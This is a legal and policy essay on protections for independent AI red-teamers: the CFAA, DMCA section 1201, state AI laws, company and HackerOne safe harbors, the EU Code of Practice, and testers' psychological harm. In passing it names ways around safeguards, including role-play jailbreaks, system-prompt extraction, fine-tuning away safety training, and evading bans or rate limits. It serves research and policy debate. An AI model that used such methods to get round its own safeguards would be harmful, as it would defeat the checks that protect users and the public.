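For years lawyers worried that breaking a website's terms, for example by lying on a dating site, might count as unauthorized access and therefore be a crime. The Supreme Court reduced this worry in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database in exchange for money hadn't exceeded authorized access, because his job gave him access to the database and his improper motive didn't matter. The court didn't decide whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits without a technical barrier.

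By this reasoning, a tester who types a forbidden request into their own account is probably not hacking. Logging in with a stolen key or using a flaw to read other customers' conversations would be a much clearer violation.

Returning after a ban carries more legal risk than breaking the terms of use. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that had kept collecting data from the site after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The court said that breaking the terms of use was not enough for liability under the CFAA, but continuing after Facebook had withdrawn permission was. A tester who opens a second account after a similar written notice could face the same argument.

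Prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone under the CFAA for good-faith testing of an AI model. Companies have used the law against people who bypassed AI safeguards for other purposes. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group under the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, accusing its members of using stolen customer keys to make harmful images with Microsoft's AI service and of selling that access to others. The alleged theft and resale make this case a poor guide to what would happen to a tester with a legitimate account.

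In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced a policy that helps testers in two ways. First, prosecutors should not bring federal charges for breaking terms of service alone. They should concentrate on people who had no authorization, or who knowingly entered a part of a computer that was closed to them, such as other users' email. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) connects this limit to the *Van Buren* decision. Second, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, even when it technically violates the CFAA.

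### The definition of good-faith security research

The 2022 definition has four parts, and a tester has to satisfy all of them:

1. The tester gets into a computer "solely" to test, investigate or fix a problem in good faith.
2. The problem is "a security flaw or vulnerability".
3. The tester works in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
4. The tester uses the findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that type of device or online service, or of the people who use it.

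The word "solely" makes the first part strict. The Department of Justice gives the example of someone who looks for vulnerabilities to extort the devices' owners, which is not good faith even if the person calls it research. The third part concerns how the tester planned the work, so a careful tester might still qualify if something went wrong. The word "primarily" makes the fourth part looser and seems to leave room for a tester who also wants to publish a paper.

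A tester who counts the men in fifty generated images of surgeons is honestly investigating a problem, the images harm nobody, and the results could help users. But a bias toward male surgeons doesn't give anyone data or control they shouldn't have, so it is hard to call a security flaw. The same is true of a chatbot that insults people. The word "safety" appears only in the fourth part, which covers how the tester uses the findings, and it doesn't widen the second part's requirement of a security flaw.

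The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, has suggested a broader reading. In comments on a copyright exemption with similar wording, it argued that a biased or discriminatory output might itself be a security flaw, since correcting it would improve the system's security or safety. That reading would turn almost any defect into a security flaw. The Copyright Office declined to adopt it for the exemption, partly because nobody had formally asked for an expansion and the evidence might have been insufficient.

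The first half of the 2022 policy still covers a bias tester who only breaks the terms while using their own account. The policy protects bias testers less clearly when they enter a system without permission. If two researchers each entered a company's hiring system this way, one to look for a password leak and the other to see whether it rejects older applicants, only the first could easily call the work security research.

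Even a good-faith security researcher has limited protection from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions* quotes the instruction to decline prosecution when the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and "intended" to carry out, good-faith security research. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. But this is an enforcement policy, which a later administration can rewrite without Congress. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that it doesn't affect civil suits, so a company could still sue a tester under the CFAA even if the government wouldn't prosecute. States also have their own computer crime laws, which the federal policy doesn't change.

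### Section 1201 and the 2024 petition

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids getting around technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had in mind measures such as the encryption on DVDs, but software is copyrighted too, so testers worried that the law might cover a chatbot's safeguards. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research.

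In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, joined the request and widened it to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover discrimination, toxic output and copyright infringement. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office about the request. Opponents, mostly from the software and entertainment industries, said the exemption was far too broad, and one of their lawyers said it would reach "any computer under the sun".

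The Copyright Office recommended denying the petition, mainly because section 1201 probably doesn't forbid what the testers were doing. The final rule from the Library of Congress (2024) followed the Office's recommendations. The table below gives the Office's view of each technique. A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time, and fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples.

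| Technique | Does it violate section 1201? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | No | The tester logs in with valid credentials |
| Pausing between requests to stay under a rate limit | Probably not | This is closer to obeying the limit than evading it |
| Switching internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Probably not | The limit doesn't effectively control access to a work |
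| Using jailbreak prompts | Probably not | The system processes them like any other prompt |
| Fine-tuning a model in a way that weakens its safety training | Probably not | Safety training is unlikely to be an effective access control |
| Breaking into the login system | Possibly | Passwords are a standard access control |

The reasoning about jailbreaks depends on how a chatbot's filter differs from a password system, which keeps out everyone who lacks the password. The filter lets through an almost unlimited variety of prompts and blocks some others, often inconsistently. A tester who disguises a question about malware as role-play has written a prompt that passes the filter, without disabling it or decrypting anything.

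NTIA agreed with most of this but thought that one kind of jailbreak could violate section 1201. Developers often give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train the model not to reveal them. In NTIA's view, a tester who uses a jailbreak to extract those instructions has circumvented a technological measure. The Copyright Office disagreed, so the legal question is still open. Testers have good reason to look for a model's hidden instructions if they want to know why it behaves as it does.

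The Copyright Office also found that an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't solve the testers' practical problem, because the developers of closed models control access to them and could still ban testers. The Office saw a danger in granting an unnecessary exemption, because people might infer that similar activities without an exemption were illegal.

The evidence for a chilling effect was weak. Supporters said that fear of section 1201 was discouraging research, but they named no project that anyone had dropped for that reason. Southen had kept opening accounts, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim over them. NTIA was more willing to accept researchers' general statements. This kind of harm is difficult to prove, since people rarely write up studies they decided not to do. The Office didn't insist on lawsuits or threatening letters, but a single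 named project would have made the supporters' case much stronger.

The research itself fared better. The Office called it valuable and probably noninfringing, and suggested that Congress might want to act.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the decision but saw a serious gap in it. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, who wrote the center's analysis, said that a tester threatened under section 1201 for using common techniques might now have grounds to call the threat baseless. But testers had not won an exemption. Breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal, whereas breaking it for security research might qualify for the existing exemption. Geiger and Chopra had a stake in both outcomes, since the Hacking Policy Council had campaigned for the exemption and the clarification, but their description of a partial win seems accurate. A court could find the Office's reasoning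 persuasive, but the Office based it on a thin record, and a judge with different facts could reach another conclusion.

In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on October 28, 2026 that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes a petition for the security research exemption, so that exemption will probably continue until October 2030. The Office has also grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but its overview of the proceeding doesn't specify whether any of them covers AI testing. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies a month later.

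A new petition for AI testing would need better evidence than the last one, and it would also have to address access to other people's servers. The security research exemption applies to devices that the researcher lawfully acquired, or to systems whose owner or operator has authorized the work. An independent tester of a closed chatbot has neither a lawfully acquired device nor authorization. In 2024 the Copyright Office said it would have "significant reservations" about an exemption for using other people's servers without a legal right to do so. Among other things, it would have to consider the cost of running the model for the extra requests, and whether this might make companies less able to offer free or cheap services.

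### State AI laws and a comparison with Belgium

Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on the most capable AI models in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills come from seven states, and four of them have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found that the bills place duties on large developers and that none regulates researchers or creates a new offense for them. But none includes a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

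The wording of some bills could still include such research among the risks that developers have to plan for. Michigan's bill and one of the Illinois bills, which have not become law, refer to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" without distinguishing a criminal from a security tester with a signed contract. California's SB 53, which is law, and several similar measures refer to a model acting without meaningful human oversight. This clearly excludes a test that a person directs, but it might not exclude an automated scanner that a company has hired someone to run on its systems.

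Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that also damages the integrity or availability of data or a system, so an authorized test isn't a cyberattack. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states but points out that it is only a definition. A developer may still refuse the tester's requests or treat them as misuse. The definition also gives independent testers little protection, because nobody has authorized their work.

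Ordinary security research comes nowhere near the thresholds in these laws, which apply to disasters. Michigan's bill, for example, requires more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io acknowledges this but still expects a chilling effect. It argues that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will restrict abilities that could in theory lead to one, and will therefore have another reason to refuse ambiguous requests about security. Disclose.io labels this an inference, since nothing in the bills requires developers to refuse such requests. The inference is plausible, but developers were already refusing them before anyone drafted the bills, so it would be hard to tell how many refusals the laws had caused. For someone testing the model's safeguards, a refusal is just a result, but the test would end if the developer also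 closed their account over the request.

Belgium has gone further than any of these states. Since 2023 its law has protected people who look for vulnerabilities in computer systems without the owner's permission, as long as they intend no harm, do no more than is necessary to confirm the vulnerability, and promptly report it to the organization and to the national cybersecurity center. They also need the center's consent before publishing. The law gives researchers a legal defense that doesn't depend on a prosecutor's policy or a company's promise.

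The Belgian law would help an AI tester less. It covers vulnerabilities, so a test for stereotyped pictures would probably fall outside it, much as it falls outside the American definition. The law also wouldn't stop a developer in California from closing a Belgian tester's account.

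## Company promises not to sue or ban good-faith testers

A developer can waive its own contract terms, promise not to sue and leave a tester's account open, although it can't change hacking or copyright law. Since 2024 a group of researchers has asked AI companies to do all three, and so far the companies have agreed to only some of these requests.

### Legal and technical safe harbors

A legal safe harbor is a developer's promise not to take legal action against testers who meet set conditions. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict testers' accounts because of the testing. A company can offer one without the other, and a tester who has only the legal kind can still lose access during a study.

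Both promises bind only the company that makes them. If a tester gets an image generator to make a fake nude of a singer, the singer could still sue even if the developer has promised not to. The developer can at most vouch for the tester's good faith. GitHub, a site that hosts software code, goes a little further for security research. If a report affects another company, GitHub won't share even anonymous details with that company until it commits not to take legal action against the tester.

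A company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors. The main proposal for AI safe harbors, by Longpre and colleagues, would protect testers from civil liability only. They say that asking a model for certain content can be a crime whatever the reason, and they want governments to issue guidelines or pass laws for such cases. A company's permission still helps testers under hacking law, because it is hard to accuse someone of unauthorized access when the owner has authorized it.

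The last gap is that a company's promise doesn't bind other companies, and many chatbots run on a model that another company supplies. A tester who attacks an airline's chatbot with the airline's permission may also be sending prompts that the model's developer forbids, and the developer hasn't promised not to sue or ban the tester.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues published their paper in March 2024 together with an open letter asking AI companies to adopt both kinds of safe harbor. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which had earlier proposed a similar protection for research on social media, published the authors' summary. One of the 23 authors was Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney had banned.

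The paper compares the policies of seven companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. None had a full safe harbor for testing beyond security. Anthropic and Meta protected security research but kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" if testers immediately reported any forbidden outputs, but made no explicit legal promise. Inflection and Midjourney offered no protection. The paper is inconsistent about Google. Its table lists Google as having a bug bounty but no safe harbor, while its text includes Google among the companies that protect security research.

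OpenAI came closest to making this promise. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research". This is decent evidence that this sort of pressure can work. The authors thought the new wording was still ambiguous, and OpenAI did not reply when they emailed to ask how its usage policy treated research.

The companies also said little about bans. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described in any detail how they enforced their usage policies, and the authors found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

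Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and people they worked with for evidence of the effects on testers. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the testers' anonymity. Many testers apparently wait for someone else to go first, then copy what that person did without being punished. Others share sensitive findings only with close contacts. There was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programs, and some applicants to such programs never heard back. In a talk also called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that less prominent researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

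This evidence shows that these problems exist but not how common they are. It isn't a survey, and the authors acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start testing. The people in it also had an obvious interest in getting a safe harbor. Three of the authors, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, later made a stronger claim in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), accusing companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" researchers who expose safety flaws. That seems too strong for OpenAI, whose enforcement the original paper called "often lax".

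The proposal itself has two parts. In the legal commitment, a company would promise to:

- neither sue nor threaten good-faith testers who follow its disclosure rules
- treat their work as authorized under hacking law, and make no claim under section 1201
- waive any terms of service that forbid the research, for that research only
- make the testers' good faith known if anyone else takes legal action against them

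Under the technical commitment, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize testers' accounts. It would not restrict research because the work went against its interests, and it would run an access program with independent and timely review. It would offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. Testers would have to stay within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly.

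Both commitments would cover every kind of flaw, including outputs that usage policies forbid. The authors consider the most important condition of the legal commitment to be that the company is not the only judge of good faith. Otherwise, a company could offer a safe harbor and then decide that an embarrassing study didn't qualify.

The authors suggest two ways to carry this out. In one, universities, nonprofits or government bodies would decide which researchers get access and give them keys to the model. Each organization would be responsible for any misuse traced to its keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Because a company could accept only a few partners or exclude its critics, the authors suggest letting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing resources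 with researchers, help choose the partners.

In the other, the company keeps control of access but commits to a fair appeal. Testers register their project in advance, giving their names, institution, account key, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to explore. If the company's filters flag an account, staff look for a matching form and can suspend the account if they don't find one. Otherwise, they check that the tester belongs to a recognized research institution, that the prompts fit the plan and that the tester hasn't broken the disclosure rules. A tester who is suspended anyway can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a fixed time such as 30 days. The company can also ask the head of the tester's department to vouch for the work.

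Southen, an artist, would probably have failed the check on institutions, as would most hobbyists and freelance journalists. The appeals plan would work best for academics, who are already the easiest testers for a company to identify.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise now

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside testers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and limits its promise not to take legal action to testers who have acted in good faith "in our sole determination". Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty terms keep that phrase and put jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope. So the 2024 paper's two main criticisms of Anthropic, that it protected only security research and was the sole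 judge of good faith, still hold, but the paper's listing of Anthropic as having no bug bounty is out of date.

Anthropic wants to hear about jailbreaks and gives an email address for reporting them. But neither document contains a promise about accounts, and someone who emails a working jailbreak may be giving the company written evidence that they broke its usage policy. Anthropic would have little reason to punish them, and most senders are probably safe, but a cautious university lawyer might still want a written assurance.

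OpenAI's position is harder to determine. In July 2024, it promised safe harbor for "model issues research" that followed its bug bounty policy. The November 2025 version of its general policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025), welcomes good-faith hackers but contains no safe harbor, and refers readers to the bug bounty page for the rules.

OpenAI has most clearly changed which flaws it pays testers to find. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent (a program that acts on the user's behalf) if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways of evading an account ban, but not jailbreaks. Testers whose work is out of scope for a reward may still be protected, but the announcement doesn't discuss legal protection.

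Other technology companies also tend to limit their promises to security. The February 2025 safe harbor from IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as the testing or investigation of "a security flaw or vulnerability", which, like the Justice Department's definition, does not readily cover a test for bias.

### HackerOne's standard safe harbor

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, released a ready-made safe harbor for AI testing on January 20, 2026. It had earlier pressed the Justice Department to explain how the department's 2022 policy on good-faith hacking applied to AI (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that without further guidance the industry had to do this work itself.

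A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three promises. It will exempt good-faith AI research from any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with that research. It won't sue or report testers, even if they bypass technological protections. If someone else takes legal action against a tester and the tester asks for help, the company will make the tester's good faith known, as far as it has the information to do so.

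The statement's definition of good faith follows the Justice Department's but is wider in two ways. It drops the word "solely", and it covers testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". A biased or insulting answer is presumably an unintended outcome, so the statement would protect much of the testing that IBM's and Anthropic's terms leave out.

One part of the definition is still fairly narrow. The tester must use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the AI system or of "those who use such AI system", but the people an AI system harms are often not its users. The singer in the fake nude didn't use the image generator, and a job applicant doesn't use the program that rejects the application. A tester could argue that a system that harms bystanders isn't safe, and that seems the better reading, but one more phrase in the definition would have made this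 clear.

Testers have to plan their work to avoid harm and report their findings to the company while its program is active. They should ask first if they think something might fall outside the definition of good-faith testing. Signs of bad faith include demanding payment before handing over findings, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competitor.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, adds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and can't withdraw protection afterwards. If the company and the tester disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. But nobody has the job of resolving the dispute, and these rules appear in the guide rather than in the statement a company adopts, so a tester might have trouble enforcing them.

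The statement also lacks an express promise to keep testers' accounts open. If a company has exempted a tester from its terms, a ban for breaking those terms would be hard to justify, but the company's automated filters could still ban the tester. Adopting the statement also does not change which systems a program covers, so a company could apparently display the badge while its program listed only a website.

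HackerOne didn't name any adopters at the launch, and its press release (HackerOne, 2026) mentions Anthropic only as a customer. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty terms, the field for the AI safe harbor is blank. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) closed an older disclosure program that had included HackerOne's separate safe harbor for security research. HackerOne turns on the security version by default for new programs, but companies have to choose the AI version, so they will probably adopt it more slowly.

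### Protections in the EU Code of Practice

The strongest written promise is in Europe's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, but it covers few people. Companies that sign it agree to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. This includes access to the model's written reasoning, if there is any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission. They can skip all these steps for a model that is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or safer.

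A signatory may take no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. This amounts to a legal and a technical safe harbor in one sentence. In return, evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the service without permission
- intentionally access or use confidential user data illegally
- intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety
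- threaten anyone with their findings
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure

The conditions describe conduct that an outsider could check, and most of them excuse honest accidents. This is better for testers than a clause that lets the company alone judge good faith. An evaluator must also be independent of the company in finances, operations and management, which rules out most contractors.

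The protection seems to apply only to evaluators the company has chosen, not to someone with an ordinary account who tests without being asked. It also covers only systemic risks, so a test for stereotyped pictures would rarely qualify. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

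Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but CSET considers it a strong incentive that signing makes compliance with the EU AI Act easier to prove. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) asks for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions, which suggests that the nonprofit doesn't consider the current provisions sufficient.

The table compares the four texts.

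| | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne | Anthropic, May 2026 | *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone who follows the rules | Anyone who tests an adopter's AI and reports it | Anyone who follows the rules | Evaluators the company selects |
| Harmful outputs | Yes | Yes | No | Only for systemic risks |
| Promise not to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
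| Promise not to ban | Reasonable efforts | Not expressly | No | Yes |
| Judge of good faith | Not the company alone | Company and tester together | The company alone | Not specified |

### Would bad actors pose as researchers?

The main objection to safe harbors is that criminals would call themselves researchers. It holds only if companies can't tell the two apart, a safe harbor would make companies tolerate both, and the extra misuse would outweigh the benefit of what honest testers find.

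Companies mostly can't tell good-faith testers from criminals by their prompts, because both may type exactly the same request for malware. Longpre and colleagues accept that this is the hard part of a technical safe harbor, and they propose looking at other evidence, such as a registered plan or an employer who will vouch for the tester.

A legal safe harbor does not require a company to tolerate both good-faith testers and criminals. Its conditions apply to what a person did, which the company or a court judges afterwards, so merely claiming to be a researcher protects nobody. Someone who sold malware would fail those conditions and could still be sued. Criminals also have little use for the promise, since most count on not being identified.

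The objection is stronger against a technical safe harbor, because companies stop misuse in progress by suspending accounts. If a promise prevented a company from acting until it had investigated, a criminal with a plausible story could continue the misuse during the investigation. The 2024 proposal mostly avoids this problem by letting the company suspend first. Registered accounts then get a review and an appeal, while unregistered accounts get no special treatment.

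Some risk remains, because a criminal could steal a registered tester's key or a real researcher could turn out to be malicious. If either obtained working instructions for a weapon, the company couldn't take them back by finding bad faith later. Companies therefore have good reason to check people before giving them access to test for harms like that, but the same precaution would do more harm than good in tests for insults and stereotypes.

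Reviewing appeals would also take staff time. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Presumably very few belonged to testers. But if one banned user in a thousand claimed to be a tester, the company would have 11,400 claims to review in half a year. At an hour each, that is full-time work for about a dozen people. A large developer could afford this, and registration would reduce the work because staff could set aside claims from people who had never filed a plan.

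Nobody seems to have measured how much extra misuse a safe harbor would cause. Longpre and colleagues admit that their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments, but they point out that the present system also does harm, because bans discourage honest testers from studying weaknesses that malicious users are already exploiting. Bans are less of a deterrent to criminals, who can open another account and carry on, than to university researchers, who have to worry about the terms of service.

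### A ban halfway through a study

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot refuses hateful requests as reliably in Yoruba or Tamil as in English. The student plans to send 200 requests in each of ten languages. After 1,000 requests, an automated filter closes the account.

Anthropic's bounty terms would give the student no promise to rely on, because harmful content is out of scope. If the company had adopted HackerOne's statement, the student could argue that the rules behind the ban no longer applied to the study, but the statement sets no deadline for the company to answer. The student would have the best case as an evaluator chosen under the European code, though the company might say the ban wasn't retaliation because the filter couldn't identify the student. The company would find it harder to explain refusing to reopen the account after learning whose it was.

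Under the 2024 proposal, a student who had registered might get a decision within 30 days, but by then the company may have updated the model. If the student had tested five languages on the old version and tested five more on the new one, the results couldn't be compared properly, because a difference between English and Tamil might be a difference between versions. So a useful technical safe harbor would restore access to the same version, or pay for the student to start again. Longpre and colleagues list steady access to an unchanging model among researchers' needs, but their proposed commitment doesn't include it.

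The student can limit the damage from a ban by mixing the languages instead of finishing one at a time. A ban halfway through would then leave 100 requests in every language rather than 200 in only five of them. The margin of error would grow from about seven percentage points to about ten, but the study would still be worth publishing.

Opening a second account would weaken the student's claim to good faith and, after a written ban, increase the legal risk. It would be better for the student to stop testing, save the records and write to the company with the research plan attached. The company should be free to pause a suspicious account before asking questions, since nobody can read every conversation as it happens. Once it has the plan, it has much less excuse for leaving the account closed for a month.

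### Whether invited access is enough

Companies could answer that a serious tester should apply to one of their access programs. OpenAI selects and commissions a network of outside red teamers. Johnson reports that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also takes applications for a separate researcher access program and occasionally runs private bounties on specific harms such as biological risk. Anthropic also invites applications, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* page, and testers it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

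Programs that invite testers give them permission from the start. For tests involving biological weapons, where a successful attack on the model is dangerous in itself, these programs are probably better than a general safe harbor, because the company can check who the testers are.

Inviting selected testers is often a poor substitute for protecting independent ones. The company chooses the people and usually the subject, and it can exclude a critic without giving a reason. It also has to predict which outsiders will find something, although much of the value of independent testing comes from people nobody thought to ask. The European code reduces the problem by requiring published selection criteria and protecting the evaluators' right to publish, but the company still chooses the evaluators. Midjourney probably would not have commissioned Southen's study, since the most likely result was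 evidence for a copyright lawsuit against the company.

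## Psychological harm to testers and what employers owe them

Safe harbors protect testers from lawsuits and bans but not from psychological harm caused by the material they work with. That harm may be the larger risk for employees and contractors, who already have permission to test. Researchers have described it in interviews and essays but have barely measured it, so it is hard to say how much protection employers should provide.

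### How red teaming differs from content moderation

Content moderators review what other people post and remove what breaks a platform's rules. Red teamers deal with much the same subjects, including graphic violence, hate speech and child abuse, but they also help create the material. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a tester may take on the persona of a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan that such a person might use against the system, and then judge how harmful the system's response is. Some testers first study hate groups to learn how members behave. Others play a vulnerable user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice.

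Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risks. Research on these workers mentions two harms in particular, secondary trauma and moral injury. Secondary trauma means symptoms such as nightmares and intrusive thoughts in people who encounter others' suffering through their work. Moral injury means guilt and shame after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. A moderator who watches a video of a beating is at risk of secondary trauma. A tester who spends an afternoon persuading a chatbot to encourage suicide sees no victim but may be ashamed of having been good at it, so blurring the screen would help the tester less than the moderator.

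Repeated exposure to traumatic content at work is one of the criteria for diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers. It is less clear how the criterion applies to an AI-generated image of an event that never happened.

Testers are better off than moderators in some ways. A tester usually knows what they have asked for, while a moderator can't predict the next item in the queue. The people in a generated picture also usually don't exist. So the tester's active part in the work doesn't by itself prove that testing is worse than moderation.

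### What testers report

For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, then held workshops with 14 to check the findings. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red teaming, and most of those also moderated content or labeled data. One interviewee had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" and bring the language back to the team. The researchers found that the better workers got at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. A survey respondent described content work as "scarring [their] brain for money", though it isn't clear that this person was a red teamer.

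On average, the workers reported milder symptoms than those in the quotations. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts scored 2.56 on a seven-point scale, which the researchers call rare, and sleep was "fair" to "good". People with more hours of exposure slept worse. Red teamers had a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the whole group had 30 to 40. But the averages for sleep and nightmares combine all the workers, and nine red teamers would be too few for a reliable average of their own. Moral injury was one of the three challenges that workshop participants were least inclined to call accurate, although only one participant identified as an AI tester. The study also probably missed people who had found the work unbearable and left.

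In a first-person account in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote that red teaming takes "a deep emotional toll", and that they would remember one picture of a dead face for "way too long". They suggested a motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Accounts like this are good evidence that the work can hurt people, but not of how often it does, because they come from people who were upset enough to write.

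*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early red-teaming exercise, which produced 38,961 published attacks. It reports that red teamers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. However, the only well-being survey it describes in detail went to people who reviewed finished transcripts, not to the 324 crowdworkers who attacked the model. Fifteen reviewers sent in 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive. Anthropic sent the survey out by hand and people answered irregularly, so someone who disliked the work could easily have skipped it. Pendse and colleagues cite these results as coming from red teamers, but the 2022 paper offers little beyond informal feedback from the attackers themselves.

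*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), from Google's AI lab DeepMind, came closer to measuring the effect on attackers. In two pilots, 120 people in total tried to make a chatbot break its rules. None reported that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without harmful language, but only 14 thought they had seen any harmful language. In one of the tasks that followed, 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) reported a worse effect.

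Labeling toxic text seems to be harder on people than the testing in DeepMind's pilots. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), about 62% of annotators said it harmed their well-being more than similar tasks did. That figure uses each person's worst answer from repeated surveys, which raises it. Still, the gap suggests that DeepMind's pilot testers were fine mainly because the chatbot rarely gave them anything upsetting. The pilots provide little evidence about testers whose attacks keep working.

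More recent research has added interviews but few numbers. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Most of their employers offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, help explain the lack of numbers. They examined 143 papers that validate psychological measures in related occupations and found 12 measures that researchers could adapt to content reviewing, but also serious gaps in regions where much of this work takes place.

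No one seems to have published a validated measurement that compares red teamers with similar workers. Employers are best placed to make one, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that monitoring testers' moods can become workplace surveillance, and that very bad results would increase the employer's legal liability.

### Evidence from moderators, soldiers and a virtual experiment

Pendse and colleagues try to fill this gap by analogy. They didn't measure harm in red teamers, so a company that sells testing or wellness services would be wrong to cite their paper as if they had.

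Testers can be compared to content moderators. In a survey of 188 moderators that the paper cites, 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, and those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. The paper's wording is "only 93.1%", which may be an editing slip, so anyone using the figure should check the original. The link with exposure is relevant to testers, but many moderators screen thousands of images or videos a day, and a tester who works with such content for 15 hours a week sees much less.

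The paper also uses a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiment. Participants gave what looked like electric shocks of increasing voltage to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a word-memory task. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies and behavior showed stress. Participants who could communicate with her only through text also showed more stress than at baseline, though less than those who could see and hear her. The experiment shows that mistreating a machine can upset people, but not that the stress lasts. It also differs from much of testers' work, which involves asking a model for bad content rather than hurting a character who protests.

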